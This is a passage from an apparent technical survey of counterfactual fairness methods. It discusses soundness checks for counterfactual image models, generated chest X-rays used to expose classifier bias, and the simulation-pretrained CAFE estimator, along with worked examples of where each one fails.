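Measured unfairness was always lower on the inferred counterfactuals than on the true ones, by over 40% in the first two rows. The adversarial method was still by far the fairest on the true counterfactuals, although its accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 99.5% for a predictor without a fairness penalty. The method may perform worse on real customers, whose hidden traits might not follow the graph that both it and the simulator assume.

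### Checks that need no true counterfactuals

Some errors in generated counterfactuals can be detected without knowing the correct counterfactual. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three checks from properties that Pearl and others proved for all structural causal models. Let f(x, a, a′) be the counterfactual generated from image x when the attribute changes from a to a′.

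- *Composition*: changing nothing returns the original, f(x, a, a) = x.
- *Reversibility*: changing the attribute and then changing it back returns the original, f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x.
- *Effectiveness*: the new image shows the new attribute. A classifier trained to recognise the attribute usually judges this.

Monteiro and colleagues also apply the first two operations several times in a row, which makes small distortions easier to see. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that, for an autoencoder, composition measures how well the network reconstructs its input.

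*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on composition and reversibility. Only the effectiveness check would detect the problem. For a table, if the auditor measures effectiveness just by reading the column for A, a flipped record passes all three checks because that column shows the new value.

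Correct counterfactuals can also fail the effectiveness test. In the shift model, scores average 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so the best classifier assigns everyone above 1 to group 1. Someone in group 0 with a score of −2 would have scored 0 in group 1, but the classifier would assign that counterfactual to group 0. The test would reject 16% of the correct counterfactuals for group 0, while a generator that wrongly gave everyone a score of 4 would always pass.

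Some diffusion models exaggerate in a similar way. They use *guidance*, which strengthens the influence of the requested attributes on the image. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not report composition, on the grounds that the measure is ill-defined for guided models.

Reversibility holds only if each record fits a single value of the background factors. In the degree example, take a non-graduate from group 0, draw their counterfactual in group 1, then treat it as a new record and draw a counterfactual in group 0. The person ends up without a degree with probability

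3/7 + (4/7)(4/7) = 37/49

or about 76%, although both draws use the correct probabilities. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to tell whether the true equations are invertible.

A generator can also pass every check and still produce the wrong counterfactual for every person. The mirror model turns a score x from group 0 into 2 − x in group 1, and the same formula turns it back, so the model satisfies composition and reversibility exactly. Its group 1 scores have the same distribution as those of the shift model, so a classifier assigns them to group 1 equally often. The mirror model passes because it is a causal model, and the checks only test whether a generator behaves like some causal model.

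### Chest X-rays with another age or sex

Medical images have no sex column for an auditor to flip, but a classifier can often recognise a patient's sex from the image. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses generated X-rays to test classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. In its causal graph, sex, age, race, lung size and the disease all influence the image. Each patient gets 16 counterfactual images, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, with race kept fixed.

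Classifiers with known biases were used to test whether these images expose bias. One bias came from adding a constant to every female patient's score before converting it to a probability. Another came from removing most of the sick men and healthy women from the training data, and a third from making older patients in the data more likely to be sick. Each bias was increased in three steps, for nine steps in all. The ordinary prediction error rose in an average of 6.33 steps, while the counterfactual error, averaged over the 16 images, rose in 8.66. For example, adding 1 to women's scores left the ordinary error almost unchanged (0.444 without the bias, 0.443 with it) but raised the counterfactual error from 0.594 to 0.771.

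These results support using the images to rank classifiers by bias, but the absolute numbers are harder to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained the classifier on images from one database and tested it on another, even the version without deliberate bias changed its decision on 14.3% of the counterfactual images. Some of these changes may reflect sensitivity to age or sex, and others distortions introduced by the generator. The composition check, which regenerates each X-ray with the patient's own age and sex, would help to separate the two. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their measures depend on how realistic and causally valid the generator is.

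The generator also keeps lung size at its actual value. Men have larger lungs than women on average, so a woman's counterfactual image as a man is not the X-ray she would have had as a man. It is a path-specific counterfactual, suitable for testing whether the classifier responds to signs of sex other than lung size.

### Learning from simulated counterfactuals

Real datasets don't contain a person's counterfactual record, so CAFE, the method by Han and colleagues that averages over causal graphs, trains on simulated data. A program generates a random causal graph, assigns random functions to it and uses them to produce artificial individuals. It then changes one variable and computes each individual's counterfactual. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns to predict the resulting outcome from the change, the individual's actual record and a table of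 ordinary records. After training on many of these simulations, the transformer can take a new dataset and, without further training, return a probability for each of 5,000 ranges of the outcome.

CAFE had the lowest error of eight methods on six of seven artificial test datasets. On one dataset with several common causes, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for the next best method and 0.74 for assuming that nothing would change. On another, its error was 1.20, only slightly lower than the 1.37 for assuming no change.

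Han and colleagues also tested CAFE on a simulated valve factory with 104 hidden variables that violate the method's assumptions. CAFE predicted whether a valve would have passed inspection under a different pressing force with 98% accuracy at one force and 100% at another. In the smaller version of the simulator, assuming that the inspection result would stay the same was 93% and 12% accurate. The true counterfactuals are known in a simulator, so this is better evidence than a comparison with an assumed model, but it does not show that CAFE would be equally accurate for people.

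*FairPFN* relies on the same kind of pretraining but returns a fair prediction, whereas CAFE returns a distribution for the counterfactual outcome.

CAFE has the advantage of needing no graph, but it has no input for what an auditor usually knows about the graph. One of Han and colleagues' own tests shows how this can be a drawback. The test has three variables, T, X and Y, with a correlation of one half between every pair, and six causal orders fit such data equally well. If T rises by one unit, Y stays the same in the three orders that put Y before T, rises by a half in the two that begin with T, and rises by a third in the remaining one. CAFE is meant to give all six orders equal weight, and with 1,000 records it nearly did.

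Now let T be the sensitive attribute. If it is a root attribute, only the two orders that begin with T are possible, and both give a rise of a half. CAFE's target instead puts a probability of one half on no change at all, and its average rise is

(1/3)(1/2) + (1/6)(1/3) = 2/9

An auditor who relied on that average would underestimate the attribute's effect by more than half, because the average includes scenarios in which a person's income determines their sex.
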